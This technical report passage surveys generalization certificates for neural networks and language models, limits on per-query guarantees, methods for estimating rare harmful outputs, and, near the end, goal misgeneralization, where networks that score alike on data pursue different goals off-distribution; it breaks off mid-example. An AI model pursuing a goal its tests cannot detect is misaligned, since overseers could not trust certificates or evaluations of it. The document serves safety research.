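"PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization" reports error bounds of 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and about 94% on ImageNet when the prior is not learned from the data. Under the same condition, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' Gaussian posteriors gave bounds of 21.7% on MNIST and 90.0% on CIFAR-10. Learning the prior from part of the data lowered the compression bounds to 1.4% on MNIST, 16.6% on CIFAR-10 and 40.9% on ImageNet.

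The certified network is trained in the subspace rather than copied from a network trained in the usual way. A smaller $d$ shortens its description but lowers its accuracy. An ordinary network of the same architecture would usually fit the data better, but its description would be too long for a useful bound.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a fragment of a word, from the text before it. Its usual loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. The Occam bound requires a loss with an upper limit, which this loss does not have.

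Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore mix the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the smoothed model gives it $(1-\alpha)p+\alpha/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. For GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, the loss cannot exceed about 18.9 bits. Smoothing also raises the loss on a token that the original model predicted with certainty from zero to 0.15 bits. Because $\alpha$ counts as part of the model's description, one can choose it after training.

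The tokens in a document are not independent, so Lotfi and colleagues treat each document as one example. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h)\le\hat L_S(h)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C(h)\ln2+2\ln C(h)+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}},\qquad \Delta=\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $C(h)$ is the length of the model's description in bits and $m$ is the number of documents. With ten million documents and $\alpha=0.1$, a model of 25 kilobytes pays a penalty of about 1.6 bits per token.

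To make a language model that small, they combined the random subspace with low-rank adaptation, which writes the change to a large weight matrix as a product of two thin ones. They trained a version of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) from scratch under this restriction. The bound on its loss was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. Its loss on held-out text was 10.53 bits, while an ordinary GPT-2 Small had 4.35. This means the ordinary model gives the correct token about 70 times as much probability, on geometric average, as the restricted model. The restricted model's text was often ungrammatical. Quantizing and coding the ordinary model without the subspace gave a bound of 70.76 bits.

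Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, removed the need for such extreme compression by counting tokens instead of documents. At each position, they take the expected loss on the next token given everything before it, and subtract the loss on the token that actually came next. Given the preceding text, this difference is zero on average, even though the tokens depend on each other. Azuma's inequality bounds the average of these differences in the same way that Hoeffding's does for independent quantities. The formula stays the same, except that $m$ is now the number of tokens, which is 9 billion in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 1.2 trillion in the Amber dataset.

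At that scale, they could take models that others had already trained and quantize them without changing the training at all.

| Certified model | Certificate, bits per token | Random guessing | Certificate, error in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters, quantized | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.82% |
| GPT-2, 774 million, quantized | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.50% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.50% |
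| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | 4.51 | 14.97 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | 6.39 | 14.97 | 58.26% |

The certificates get worse as models get larger because their descriptions get longer. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes 140 billion bits to describe. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1.2 trillion tokens, that description length adds about 3.6 bits per token to the bound, compared with about 1.2 for the 7B model. The larger model's lower training loss doesn't offset this increase.

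These figures reflect more than simple word statistics. Lotfi and colleagues computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The best chain used only the previous token and had a certificate of 10.5 bits. A chain that used four preceding tokens had to store so many more statistics that its certificate was 22.4 bits.

The token-level bound guarantees less than the document-level one. It limits the average loss on newly drawn next tokens, with the contexts fixed to those in the dataset. If the text contains "She opened the door and saw", the bound covers the words that might follow there, not a sentence that never appeared. Memorizing the dataset isn't enough to do well, because the redrawn word will often differ from the original. Across four sizes of GPT-2, an estimate of this average loss had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy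 on other language tasks. That is encouraging, but it rests on only four data points, and the theorem doesn't cover new contexts.

The certified model is also a 2-bit copy of the released one, and quantization can change more than the average loss. In a separate experiment, Lotfi and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and some random. As they quantized the models more coarsely, accuracy collapsed far sooner on the random sequences than on the structured ones. So a compressed copy can lose facts that the original memorized while keeping the patterns it learned.

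The 14.84-bit certificate for GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* needed far less data than the 7.61-bit certificate above, but it is much closer to random guessing. A disagreement bound has the advantage of certifying the original network rather than a compressed copy.

### Borrowing a simpler network's certificate

A distilled student's error rate is at most the average's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, and the same inequality holds for any two networks. Bazinet and colleagues use it to certify an arbitrary target network $f$ through a **surrogate** $h$, a network simple enough to have a tight bound of its own.

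Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Let $\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta)$ be the largest error probability at which $k$ or fewer errors in $m$ independent trials still occur with probability at least $\delta$. If the two networks disagree on $k$ of $m$ fresh unlabelled inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$L(f)\le L(h)+\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta).$$

The surrogate's certificate then replaces $L(h)$, and $\delta$ covers the failure probability of both steps. The bound doesn't depend on the target's size, architecture or training, except that the training must not have used the unlabelled inputs. Earlier surrogate bounds for compressed networks depended on constants that nobody could compute.

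Their targets were a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 0.50% test error, and ResNet18, an 18-layer network, for CIFAR-10, with 5.84% test error. They set aside 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. All certificates hold with 99% confidence.

| Surrogate | MNIST: surrogate's test error and certificate | MNIST: target's certificate | CIFAR-10: surrogate's test error and certificate | CIFAR-10: target's certificate |
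|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset | – | 1.78% | – | 17.36% |
| Gaussian cloud, PAC-Bayes bound | 0.82%, 2.28% | 4.83% | 11.33%, 14.04% | 28.13% |
| Compressed network | 0.89%, 2.45% | 3.45% | 14.95%, 20.15% | 35.06% |
| Network trained on examples chosen by Pick-To-Learn | – | 3.88% | – | 57.13% |

The first and last rows rely on **sample compression**. A network that can be rebuilt from a small subset of the training data is unlikely to have overfitted the rest, so its errors on the rest are informative. If an algorithm picks the subset by looking at the data, the bound must include a term for that choice. Choosing 432 examples out of 43,200 adds about 2,400 nats. Pick-To-Learn chooses its subset this way and has an especially tight bound. A random subset adds nothing, because the remaining examples are a test set for the network trained on it. The tightest certificates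 in the table therefore come from a held-out test of the surrogate.

The other surrogates had also learned nearly everything before the training that the bounds had to cover. Bazinet and colleagues pretrained each one on between 20% and 70% of the training images, and the later training added only about 40 bytes to the compressed networks and fewer than 5 nats of KL divergence to the Gaussian ones.

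On CIFAR-10, the certificates are several times the target's error, even though the surrogates' own certificates are fairly tight. When a surrogate is less accurate than its target, their disagreement rate is at least the difference between their error rates. The bound adds this disagreement rate to the surrogate's error, so it can't fall below $2L(h)-L(f)$. For the compressed surrogate, that is about 24%, even if both terms are known exactly. More accurate targets are harder to approximate closely enough with a simple surrogate.

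If the 9,000 CIFAR-10 images used to measure disagreement had labels, the target's errors could be counted on them directly. At an error rate of 5.84%, this would give an upper bound of about 6.4% on the target's true error, compared with 17.36% from the best surrogate. For MNIST, the bound would be about 0.7% instead of 1.78%. A disagreement bound is therefore useful when all the labelled data has gone into training but fresh unlabelled inputs are easy to get.

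Bazinet and colleagues also tested the method on two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates learned from the targets' own answers on the unlabelled reviews. This made them disagree less with the targets, but the bound then had to cover every possible compressed surrogate. The loss could not exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a certificate of 0.059, while GPT-2 had a test loss of 0.010 and a certificate of 0.152, which is close to the maximum.

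The disagreement term is also useful by itself. In the best settings, it bounds the difference in error rate between each of the two models and its copy quantized to 4 bits per weight at about 2 percentage points, without a certificate for either network. In principle, the same measurement could extend the LLaMA2 certificates for next-token error from the 2-bit copies to the original models, given fresh text to run both on.

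### A bound that ignores the network

Khoat Than and Dat Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous generalization bounds for deep neural networks without any modification to the trained models*, proposed a bound that needs no surrogate, compression or extra data. It divides the space of labelled examples into cells and depends on the network's training loss and how many training examples fall into each cell. They drew the cells by clustering the training set, but Bazinet and colleagues object that the theorem requires cells that don't depend on that data. When Bazinet and colleagues drew the cells at random, the bound was vacuous. With cells drawn from the images set aside for measuring disagreement, the bound was 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10.

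The theorem as Bazinet and colleagues restate it has a more basic problem. Its bound depends on the network only through the training loss, so every network with zero training error gets the same certificate. A lookup table that memorizes MNIST has zero training error but a risk of 90%, so a certificate of 86.55% or less would be false for it. In this form, the theorem can therefore hold only for a network chosen before seeing the data, and Hoeffding's inequality already gives a much tighter bound for that case.

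### Testing the network directly

If someone holds back a test set and fixes the network before looking at it, the number of test errors follows a binomial distribution. With $k$ errors in $m$ examples, the certificate is simply

$$L(w)\le\overline{\mathrm{Bin}}(k,m,\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. John Langford published it in this form in 2005. It requires no prior, posterior or noise, and it certifies the trained network itself.

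A network that makes 50 errors on 10,000 test examples has a test error rate of 0.5%. If its true risk were 0.69%, there would be a 1% chance of seeing 50 errors or fewer, so the binomial bound on its risk is 0.69% at 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.63%. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would give 2.0% and the kl form for a fixed network 0.75%. The binomial bound is essentially exact, so no other argument from the same 50 errors can do much better. Even with no errors, 10,000 examples would only show that the risk is below about 0.05% at 99% confidence.

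None of the certificates in this report that were computed from training data comes close to that. What can PAC-Bayes add when a test set is available?

### Using all the data

Holding out a test set leaves fewer examples for training, which a PAC-Bayes bound can avoid, but the loss of accuracy is often small. At the rate of $n^{-0.43}$ that Nagarajan and Kolter measured on MNIST, training on 50,000 images instead of 60,000 would raise an error of 0.50% to about 0.54%. If 10,000 images can be spared, holding them out gives a much better certificate than training on everything and relying on a PAC-Bayes bound, and accuracy falls by only about 0.04 percentage points.

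The argument for PAC-Bayes is stronger when labelled data is scarce. Langford and Caruana's synthetic problem had only 100 examples. Holding back 50 of them would halve the training set, and even a perfect score on those 50 would only show, with 99% confidence, that the error rate is at most 8.8%. Retraining on all the data after the test doesn't help, because the bound applies only to the first network.

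But the tightest PAC-Bayes certificates for deep networks, those with learned priors, also hold data back.

### Explaining why a network generalizes

Zhou and colleagues intend their bound as evidence that compressibility has something to do with generalization, not as an estimate of error, for which a held-out set is better. They also proved a partial converse: the more a training procedure tends to overfit, the more bits it takes, on average, to encode the networks it produces. In their experiments, networks that fitted random labels were harder to compress.

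The bounds of Lotfi and colleagues also change with factors that should affect generalization. On image data, shuffling the pixels made the 2022 bounds worse, and starting from a pretrained network made them better. For rotated digits, building rotation symmetry into the network improved the bound. With the same training data, the document-level bounds for language models were slightly lower for all the larger models, up to 849 million parameters, than for the smallest. A test set would have shown that these networks generalize, but not that a short description is enough to guarantee it.

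*Position* (2025), a paper on how fragile generalization measures are, argues that a tight bound on a compressed network doesn't explain why the original network generalizes. Ordinary networks often have almost no training error, while the compressed ones make many training errors and get their low bounds by being small, so the bound measures how well the compression scheme works. The paper also reports that the KL divergence in the compression bound stays almost constant as the training set grows, although a good measure of difficulty should reflect how much data is available. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the marginal likelihood, ranked three datasets correctly by difficulty.

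The objection is strongest for the language models trained in a random subspace, which lose about 6 bits per token relative to an ordinary GPT-2. It is weaker for the quantized LLaMA2 models, which are copies of networks that people use. Even for these copies, one needs an extra assumption to conclude that the original generalizes for the same reason as its copy.

Lotfi and colleagues accept a related criticism of bounds with learned priors. They applied Hoeffding's inequality to the network at the centre of a learned prior, using only data that hadn't gone into learning the prior. On CIFAR-10, the resulting bound matched or beat earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with learned priors. They conclude that only bounds whose prior is independent of the data help to explain generalization, and those bounds are much looser.

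### Choosing among many networks

A test-set bound with failure probability $\delta$ applies to one network. If someone tests $M$ networks and keeps the best, each test has to use $\delta/M$ instead. For a network with 50 errors out of 10,000, testing 1,000 candidates raises the 99% confidence bound on the error rate from 0.69% to 0.87%, and testing a million raises it to about 1.0%. The increase is small, but the correction assumes that all the candidates existed before anyone looked at a test score.

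People usually look at the test scores and then decide what to try next. If each round reveals only whether the new network beat the previous best, 1,000 rounds have $2^{1{,}000}$ possible sequences of answers, and each could have led to a different final network. Covering all of them takes 693 nats, which raises the certificate for 0.5% errors to 8.6%. If each round reveals the exact number of errors, about 75 rounds have the same effect. The guarantee has to allow for this worst case, although reusing a test set probably does far less damage in practice. A fresh test set would bring the certificate back to 0.69%.

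A PAC-Bayes bound penalizes a search over posteriors only through the KL divergence, however many rounds the search takes. The penalty was 0.094 nats per training example for Dziugaite and Roy's posterior and 0.070 nats per test example for those 1,000 rounds of testing. Even a heavily reused test set can therefore give a tighter guarantee than a PAC-Bayes bound whose prior does not depend on the data.

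## Single queries and rare failures

Suppose the deployed network itself made 50 errors on 10,000 held-out examples, which certifies that its risk is at most 0.63% at 95% confidence. Someone then submits a single query and wants to know how likely the network is to get it wrong.

Write $r(x)$ for the probability of failure at input $x$. If the network's answer and the correct answer are both fixed, $r(x)$ is either 0 or 1. It can lie in between if the correct answer varies, as when two people draw the same squiggle and one means a 3 and the other an 8, or if the network picks its answer at random. The risk is the average of $r$ over queries,

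$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[r(x)],$$

and a certificate limits only this average. A network with a certificate of $\varepsilon$ may fail with certainty on any set of inputs whose total probability is at most $\varepsilon$.

A group that makes up a share $g$ of all queries has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon/g$. With $\varepsilon=0.63\%$, that limit is 6.3% for a group that makes up a tenth of the queries and 63% for one that makes up a hundredth. Markov's inequality gives a similar limit for individual inputs, with $r(x)$ exceeding 12.6% for at most 5% of queries. Neither limit shows which inputs the network fails on.

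### Failures per billion queries

Popular systems answer billions of queries, so even a very low failure rate can mean many failures. The table shows, at 95% confidence, how many failures in a billion queries are possible given each kind of evidence, assuming the queries come from the same distribution as the data.

| Evidence | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures allowed per billion queries |
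|---|---|---|
| Test set of 60,000, no errors | 0.005% | 50,000 |
| kl form, 60,000 training examples, no errors, KL of zero | 0.015% | 150,000 |
| Test set of 10,000, 50 errors | 0.63% | 6.3 million |
| kl form, 60,000 training examples, no errors, KL of 5,000 nats | 8.0% | 80 million |

The second row is the best result the kl form can give with 60,000 examples. It requires a posterior equal to the prior, which leaves only the 9.2 nats that don't depend on the KL.

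Showing that the failure rate is at most one in a billion would take a test set of about 3 billion examples with no errors. The kl form of the PAC-Bayes bound would need about 15 billion examples with a KL of zero, and about 5 trillion with a KL of 5,000 nats.

More careful statistics can't close this gap. Two networks could give the same answers everywhere except on a set of inputs with total probability one in a billion, where the first is right and the second is wrong. The chance that 60,000 random examples include one of these inputs is 0.006%. If they include none, the two networks make the same errors on the data. Even a billion random examples would include none of these inputs 37% of the time.

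A failure that is rare under $D$ may also become common in use. If someone shares an input that makes the network fail, thousands of people may submit it, and the certificate does not apply to those queries.

### Why a single input is so difficult

A cleverer method might use the same data to compute a separate limit for each query. Statisticians have studied this question most closely for **conformal prediction**, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators pioneered in the 1990s. It outputs a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In a simple version for numerical answers, one fits a model to half of the data and measures its errors on the other half. The set is then an interval around each new prediction, just wide enough to have contained about 95% of those errors. The method works for any model and any data distribution, as long as the new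 example comes from the same distribution.

The 95% is again an average over inputs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. If patients under 25 make up 5% of the total, the doctor's intervals could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else, and still be right for 95% of patients.

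A per-query guarantee would require 95% coverage among patients with exactly the same characteristics $x$. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*) each proved that no method can promise this for every data distribution and still give useful intervals.

Let $x_0$ be an input that has probability zero of occurring exactly, and draw a ball around it so small that only one query in a billion falls inside. A second distribution is identical outside the ball, but inside it the correct answers are spread evenly between −1 million and 1 million. The guarantee must hold for this distribution too, so the method's intervals for inputs in the ball must have an average length of at least 1.9 million. But a training set of 60,000 examples from either distribution almost certainly contains nothing from the ball, so the method behaves almost identically under both.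 Its intervals there must therefore be nearly as long on average under the original distribution, where they may be far longer than needed. The same argument works with any number in place of 1 million, so the expected length must be infinite.

Only the expected length of the intervals has to be infinite. For each training set, a method could randomly return every possible answer with probability 95% and no answer with probability 5%. This method satisfies the guarantee at every input but is useless. Its intervals are sometimes empty, so Lei and Wasserman's statement that the intervals are unbounded with probability 1 is slightly too strong.

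A classifier's set can't be infinite, but the result is just as bad. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), if no single input has positive probability, a method with the per-query guarantee must include each possible answer with probability at least 95% at every input. If the possible answers are the ten digits, the set contains at least 9.5 of them on average, even when the input is a perfectly clear 7.

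*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies intervals for the probability that a yes-or-no outcome is "yes" at a given input. If "yes" means that a fixed network fails, this probability is $r(x)$. The interval only has to contain $r(x)$ for 95% of queries on average, which is a weaker requirement than a per-query guarantee. Even so, if inputs never repeat, the interval can't shrink to a point as the data grow. If the network fails 1% of the time at every input, Barber's formula implies that the interval's average length must be at least 10 percentage points, however many examples there are. If the network fails 20% of the time at every input, the minimum is 87.5 points.

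This is because one can observe each input only once. A network that fails 1% of the time at every input produces the same kind of data as one that always fails on a scattered 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so the interval has to allow for both. From an average risk of 1% alone, Markov's inequality gives an interval from 0 to 20% that contains the failure probability for at least 95% of queries. So in this example, no method that works for every distribution can shorten that interval by more than half.

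If an input repeats often in the sample, we can bound the failure rate on that input alone. Suppose one greeting makes up 1% of the messages to a chatbot. A sample of 60,000 messages then contains about 600 copies of it, and if the chatbot handled all of them correctly, its failure rate on that greeting is at most 0.5% with 95% confidence.

Every digital image has some positive probability, since there are only finitely many. But a 28 by 28 greyscale image with 256 levels can take about $10^{1888}$ values, so an exact repeat is very unlikely. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) extends the impossibility result to such cases. The result holds when probability is spread thinly compared with $1/n$, because some inputs are then unlikely to appear in a sample of size $n$.

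### Groups chosen in advance

A group of inputs can have its own guarantee if the data contain many of its members. One can apply the binomial test-set bound to each group separately and divide the failure probability $\delta$ among the groups. With 60,000 test examples split equally among ten groups and no errors, each group's error rate is at most 0.09%, with 95% confidence that all ten limits hold. With a hundred groups, the limit is 1.3%.

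Lei and Wasserman's method for numerical answers similarly divides the inputs into bins and guarantees coverage of 95%, or any other chosen level, within each bin. They tried it on data for about 400 cars, predicting fuel economy from horsepower with eight bins. A standard linear regression had about the right coverage overall, but its intervals were too wide for cars with low horsepower and too narrow for those with high horsepower. The binned intervals adapted to this difference.

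Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee of 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, without naming the groups. A trivial way to get this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall, since the uncovered 0.5% can make up at most 5% of any such group. They proved that essentially nothing better is possible, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of inputs that have nothing in common.

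They then allowed only groups of similar inputs, such as all the patients within some distance of a given patient. The result depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. For balls in $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$. If the VC dimension is above about $2n$, the guarantee is again no better than the trivial one, at least when it must also cover data that are exchangeable but not independent. If it is far below $gn/(\ln n)^2$, where $g$ is the smallest share of the population that a group can have, useful intervals are possible. For images with 784 pixels and balls that each contain at least 1% of the population, this requires far more than 20 million examples.

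*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, including one that uses quantile regression to get approximate coverage near a given input.

In 2024 Reuben Adams, John Shawe-Taylor and Benjamin Guedj published a PAC-Bayes bound that limits the rates of several error types at once. A cancer test, for instance, can give a correct result, a false alarm or a missed cancer. The bound uses the KL divergence to compare the training frequencies of all the outcomes with their true probabilities. The proof of the kl form still works with a many-sided die in place of the coin.

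Covering all the rates together loosens the bound only slightly when there are few outcomes. The expectation in the first step of the proof is at most the number of ways to divide $n$ examples among $M$ outcomes. For 60,000 examples, the logarithm of this number is about 21 nats for three outcomes and about 730 for the hundred cells of a ten-digit confusion matrix, which counts how often each digit is classified as each of the ten. Because the bound covers all the rates together, one can decide after seeing the data how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

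But the bound on a rare type of error is still loose if the KL is large. With a KL of 5,000 nats and no missed cancers in 60,000 training scans, the bound allows missed cancers in up to 8.0% of all scans. If only 1% of scans show cancer, the predictor could miss every one and still satisfy the bound. The bound also applies to the Gibbs predictor, so extending it to a single network requires one of the earlier derandomization arguments.

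### Assumptions that connect one input to another

The impossibility proof depends on being able to change the distribution near $x_0$ without changing it anywhere else. An assumption that rules this out makes per-query guarantees possible.

The textbook interval for linear regression is an example, as Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, point out. Assume that the answer is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise with the same variance everywhere. The interval

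$$x^\top\hat\beta\pm t\,\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+x^\top(\mathbf X^\top\mathbf X)^{-1}x}$$

then has exactly the stated coverage at every input $x$, not only on average. Here $\hat\beta$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the estimated coefficients and noise level, $\mathbf X$ contains the features of the training examples, and $t$ is a constant from the $t$-distribution. This works because the same few coefficients determine the answer everywhere, so data far from $x$ are informative about $x$. The interval widens for inputs unlike the training data.

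If the assumption is false, the guarantee may be false too. In the car example, Lei and Wasserman used a textbook regression to predict gallons per mile, which is roughly linear in horsepower. The intervals were still wrong at both ends because the noise was not uniform.

A weaker assumption is that $r(x)$ changes gradually, so nearby inputs have similar failure probabilities. One can then estimate $r(x)$ from the errors on neighbours of $x$, but this takes an enormous amount of data when inputs have many dimensions. If $r$ has a bounded slope, the best possible estimation error with $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$. For two features, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. For 784 pixels it takes $2^{786}$ times as much, or about $10^{237}$. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, but even with 15 dimensions the factor is about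 130,000.

One must also know the limit on the slope in advance. Barber cites a 1997 result by Mark Low that rules out learning it from the data. If an interval must be valid at a particular point for every function of a given smoothness, it can't become much shorter when the true function is smoother.

Two papers on certifying that a control system, such as a robot pushed around by random disturbances, stays within a safe region show how knowing the system's dynamics changes the guarantee. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assume that neither the dynamics nor any smoothness constant is known. They guarantee that at least a stated fraction of states are safe for one step, but this does not certify any particular state. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance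 Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) assume that the dynamics are known and only the distribution of disturbances is unknown. They can give a guarantee for each starting state because they can use a sample of disturbances to work out what would happen from any state. The stated confidence applies to each starting state separately.

A Bayesian analysis makes the connection through a prior over the possible tasks, so its guarantees for a given context are only as reliable as that prior.

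### Disagreement as a warning sign

PAC-Bayes provides a distribution over networks, so one could run several of them on a query and treat disagreement as a warning. If 70% of the networks read a blurry image as a 3 and 30% as an 8, at least 30% of them are wrong. If they all agree, they could still all be wrong.

Checking whether sampled networks disagree can work well on unusual inputs. For example, a pixel in the corner of the image may be black in every training example. The weights attached to it then have no effect on the training error, so minimizing the bound leaves them as spread out as they were in the prior. If a query has a bright mark in that corner, these weights affect the output. They differ from one sampled network to the next, so the networks are likely to disagree.

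The effect depends on a wide prior. With a narrow prior centred on a trained network, the weights hardly vary, even where the data leave them free, so every sampled network makes nearly the same mistakes as the one at the centre. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' learned priors seem to be an example, because voting among 100 networks barely improved on the Gibbs predictor. If the networks had made mostly different mistakes, voting would have removed most of them. With the random priors, the networks disagreed more, and voting removed more than a third of the errors. But the mean network did about as well as the vote, so many of the disagreements were on images that it got right. Disagreement is therefore probably least useful as a warning of errors under the priors that give the tightest certificates.

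With two classes, the Gibbs risk $L(Q)$ and the share $d$ of queries on which two sampled networks disagree determine how many errors a second sampled network would catch. When one network errs, the other disagrees with it with probability $d/(2L(Q))$. For a Gibbs risk of 3.4% and a disagreement rate of 1%, this probability is only 15%, so both networks err together in the other 85% of cases.

Networks drawn from the distribution fail on the same inputs when the training data lead them all to the same wrong rule. If the training set contains no sevens with a crossbar, and some other digit often has one, every network that fits the data may classify a crossed seven as that digit.

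Disagreement can't get around the impossibility results either, because it is a function of the training data and the query, and Barber's theorem covers every interval computed from those. But one can use it to choose which queries the network answers. One can decide before looking at any test labels to send the 2% of queries with the most disagreement to a person, and then test the network on the rest. If 9,800 of 10,000 test images remain and the network gets 10 of them wrong, its error rate on such queries is at most 0.17% with 95% confidence. This is still an average, but it excludes the most doubtful queries.

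### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) try to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion without running billions of queries. They estimate how often a particular token is a language model's most likely next token when input texts are drawn from a given distribution. The rare token stands in for a harmful output.

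*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares four methods on the same benchmark, which has eight input distributions and three small transformers with one, two and four layers. The chosen tokens have probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Wu and Hilton had estimated the true probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ would appear only about four times in that many runs, so its estimated probability is uncertain by nearly 50%.

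Two of the methods use **importance sampling**. They search for inputs that make the target token more likely, sample those inputs more often than they normally occur, and reduce the weight of each occurrence to compensate. If an input is a million times more common in the search than in reality, each occurrence counts for a millionth. The estimate is unbiased in principle, but it requires the exact probability of every input. The search must also find inputs that produce the token, and for the rarest tokens it often found none, so the estimate was zero.

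**Quadratic logit decomposition** (QLD) works with the activations just before the model's output layer rather than with text. It splits each activation into a part that makes the target token more likely and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder, so 10,000 inputs produce 100 million artificial activations. The method treats the two parts as independent, although its preprocessing only makes them uncorrelated. QLD tended to overestimate the probabilities, especially the lowest ones.

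Parulekar and Liu's method splits the rare event into a chain of more common ones. It scores each activation by the target token's lead over its strongest rival, so the target token ranks first when the score is above zero. The method discards the activations with the lowest scores, replaces them with copies of the others, and perturbs the copies at random while keeping their scores above the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If half the activations survive at each step, thirty steps reach a probability of about one in a billion, and the method only has to estimate a probability of one half at each step.

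The random perturbations have to produce realistic activations, so the method needs a model of how activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu fitted a Student-t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian does. In their tuning runs, a Gaussian typically gave five times the loss of the Student-t.

The new method had less bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the comparison penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD for the two-layer model. When the comparison penalized underestimates much more heavily, QLD could do better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency may suit someone worried about catastrophic failures, but QLD isn't guaranteed to overestimate for a different model.

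The earlier comparison also depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. In their error tables, importance sampling had a lower average error than QLD, but they had first corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Those probabilities would not be available in a real application.

None of these estimates is a certificate, because each one assumes something about unsampled inputs in order to estimate failure rates too low to measure from the sample. Suppose a model fails whenever some internal score is more than 6 standard deviations above its mean, and a sample of 60,000 scores looks perfectly Gaussian. The Gaussian formula gives a failure probability of one in a billion. But a sample of this size usually contains nothing above 4.5 standard deviations, and a Gaussian has a probability of 3.4 in a million above that point. If all of that probability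 were above 6, the failure rate would be more than 3,000 times higher, and the sample would probably look the same.

Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this limitation and call their estimates diagnostic evidence. Their fitted distribution may be wrong in the tail, their sampling may not run long enough, and some of the extreme activations may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark's inputs are sequences of independently drawn tokens, unlike real prompts, and the largest model has only four layers.

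Other work on rare failures makes different assumptions. Erik Jones and colleagues (2025) use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast from a small evaluation how often rare behaviour will appear at deployment scale. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) computed rare-event probabilities without sampling for wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, but trained networks do not have that structure.

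Rico Angell and colleagues (2026) study a case where a single query can have its own guarantee. A language model usually picks its answer at random, so one can run the same prompt many times. If 3,000 answers to a prompt are all harmless, the probability of a harmful answer to that prompt is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. To reach lower probabilities with fewer runs, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight the results. Both methods need a reliable way to judge whether each answer is harmful, and the result applies only to the prompt tested.

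## Networks that score alike but pursue different goals

Given enough data, a failure that affects one query in a billion would eventually show up, but a failure on inputs that the data distribution never produces would not.

Suppose two networks $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every input outside some set $B$. Under the 0-1 loss,

$$|L(f)-L(g)|\le\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in B].$$

If $D$ gives $B$ probability zero, $f$ and $g$ have equal risk and make the same errors on any training or test set drawn from $D$. An upper bound on the risk of $f$ is then also an upper bound on the risk of $g$, so even a tight bound can't rule out one network and keep the other. This applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, compression bounds and held-out tests.

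The two networks can still have different certificates, because $f$ might lie closer to the prior or have a shorter description. But if the certificate is 3% for $f$ and 8% for $g$, then 3% also bounds the risk of $g$, because the two networks have the same risk. The difference between the certificates gives no information about what either network does on $B$.

The same problem applies to goals if we define them by behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count a network's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well there, even if the network contains no representation of the goal. On this definition, the same training behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

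### An example with three weights

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and books the flight with the highest score. Alice likes cheap, non-stop, daytime flights, and her true weights are $(-1,-5,-3)$. The training data contain two lists of flights.

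| List | Alice's choice | Alternatives |
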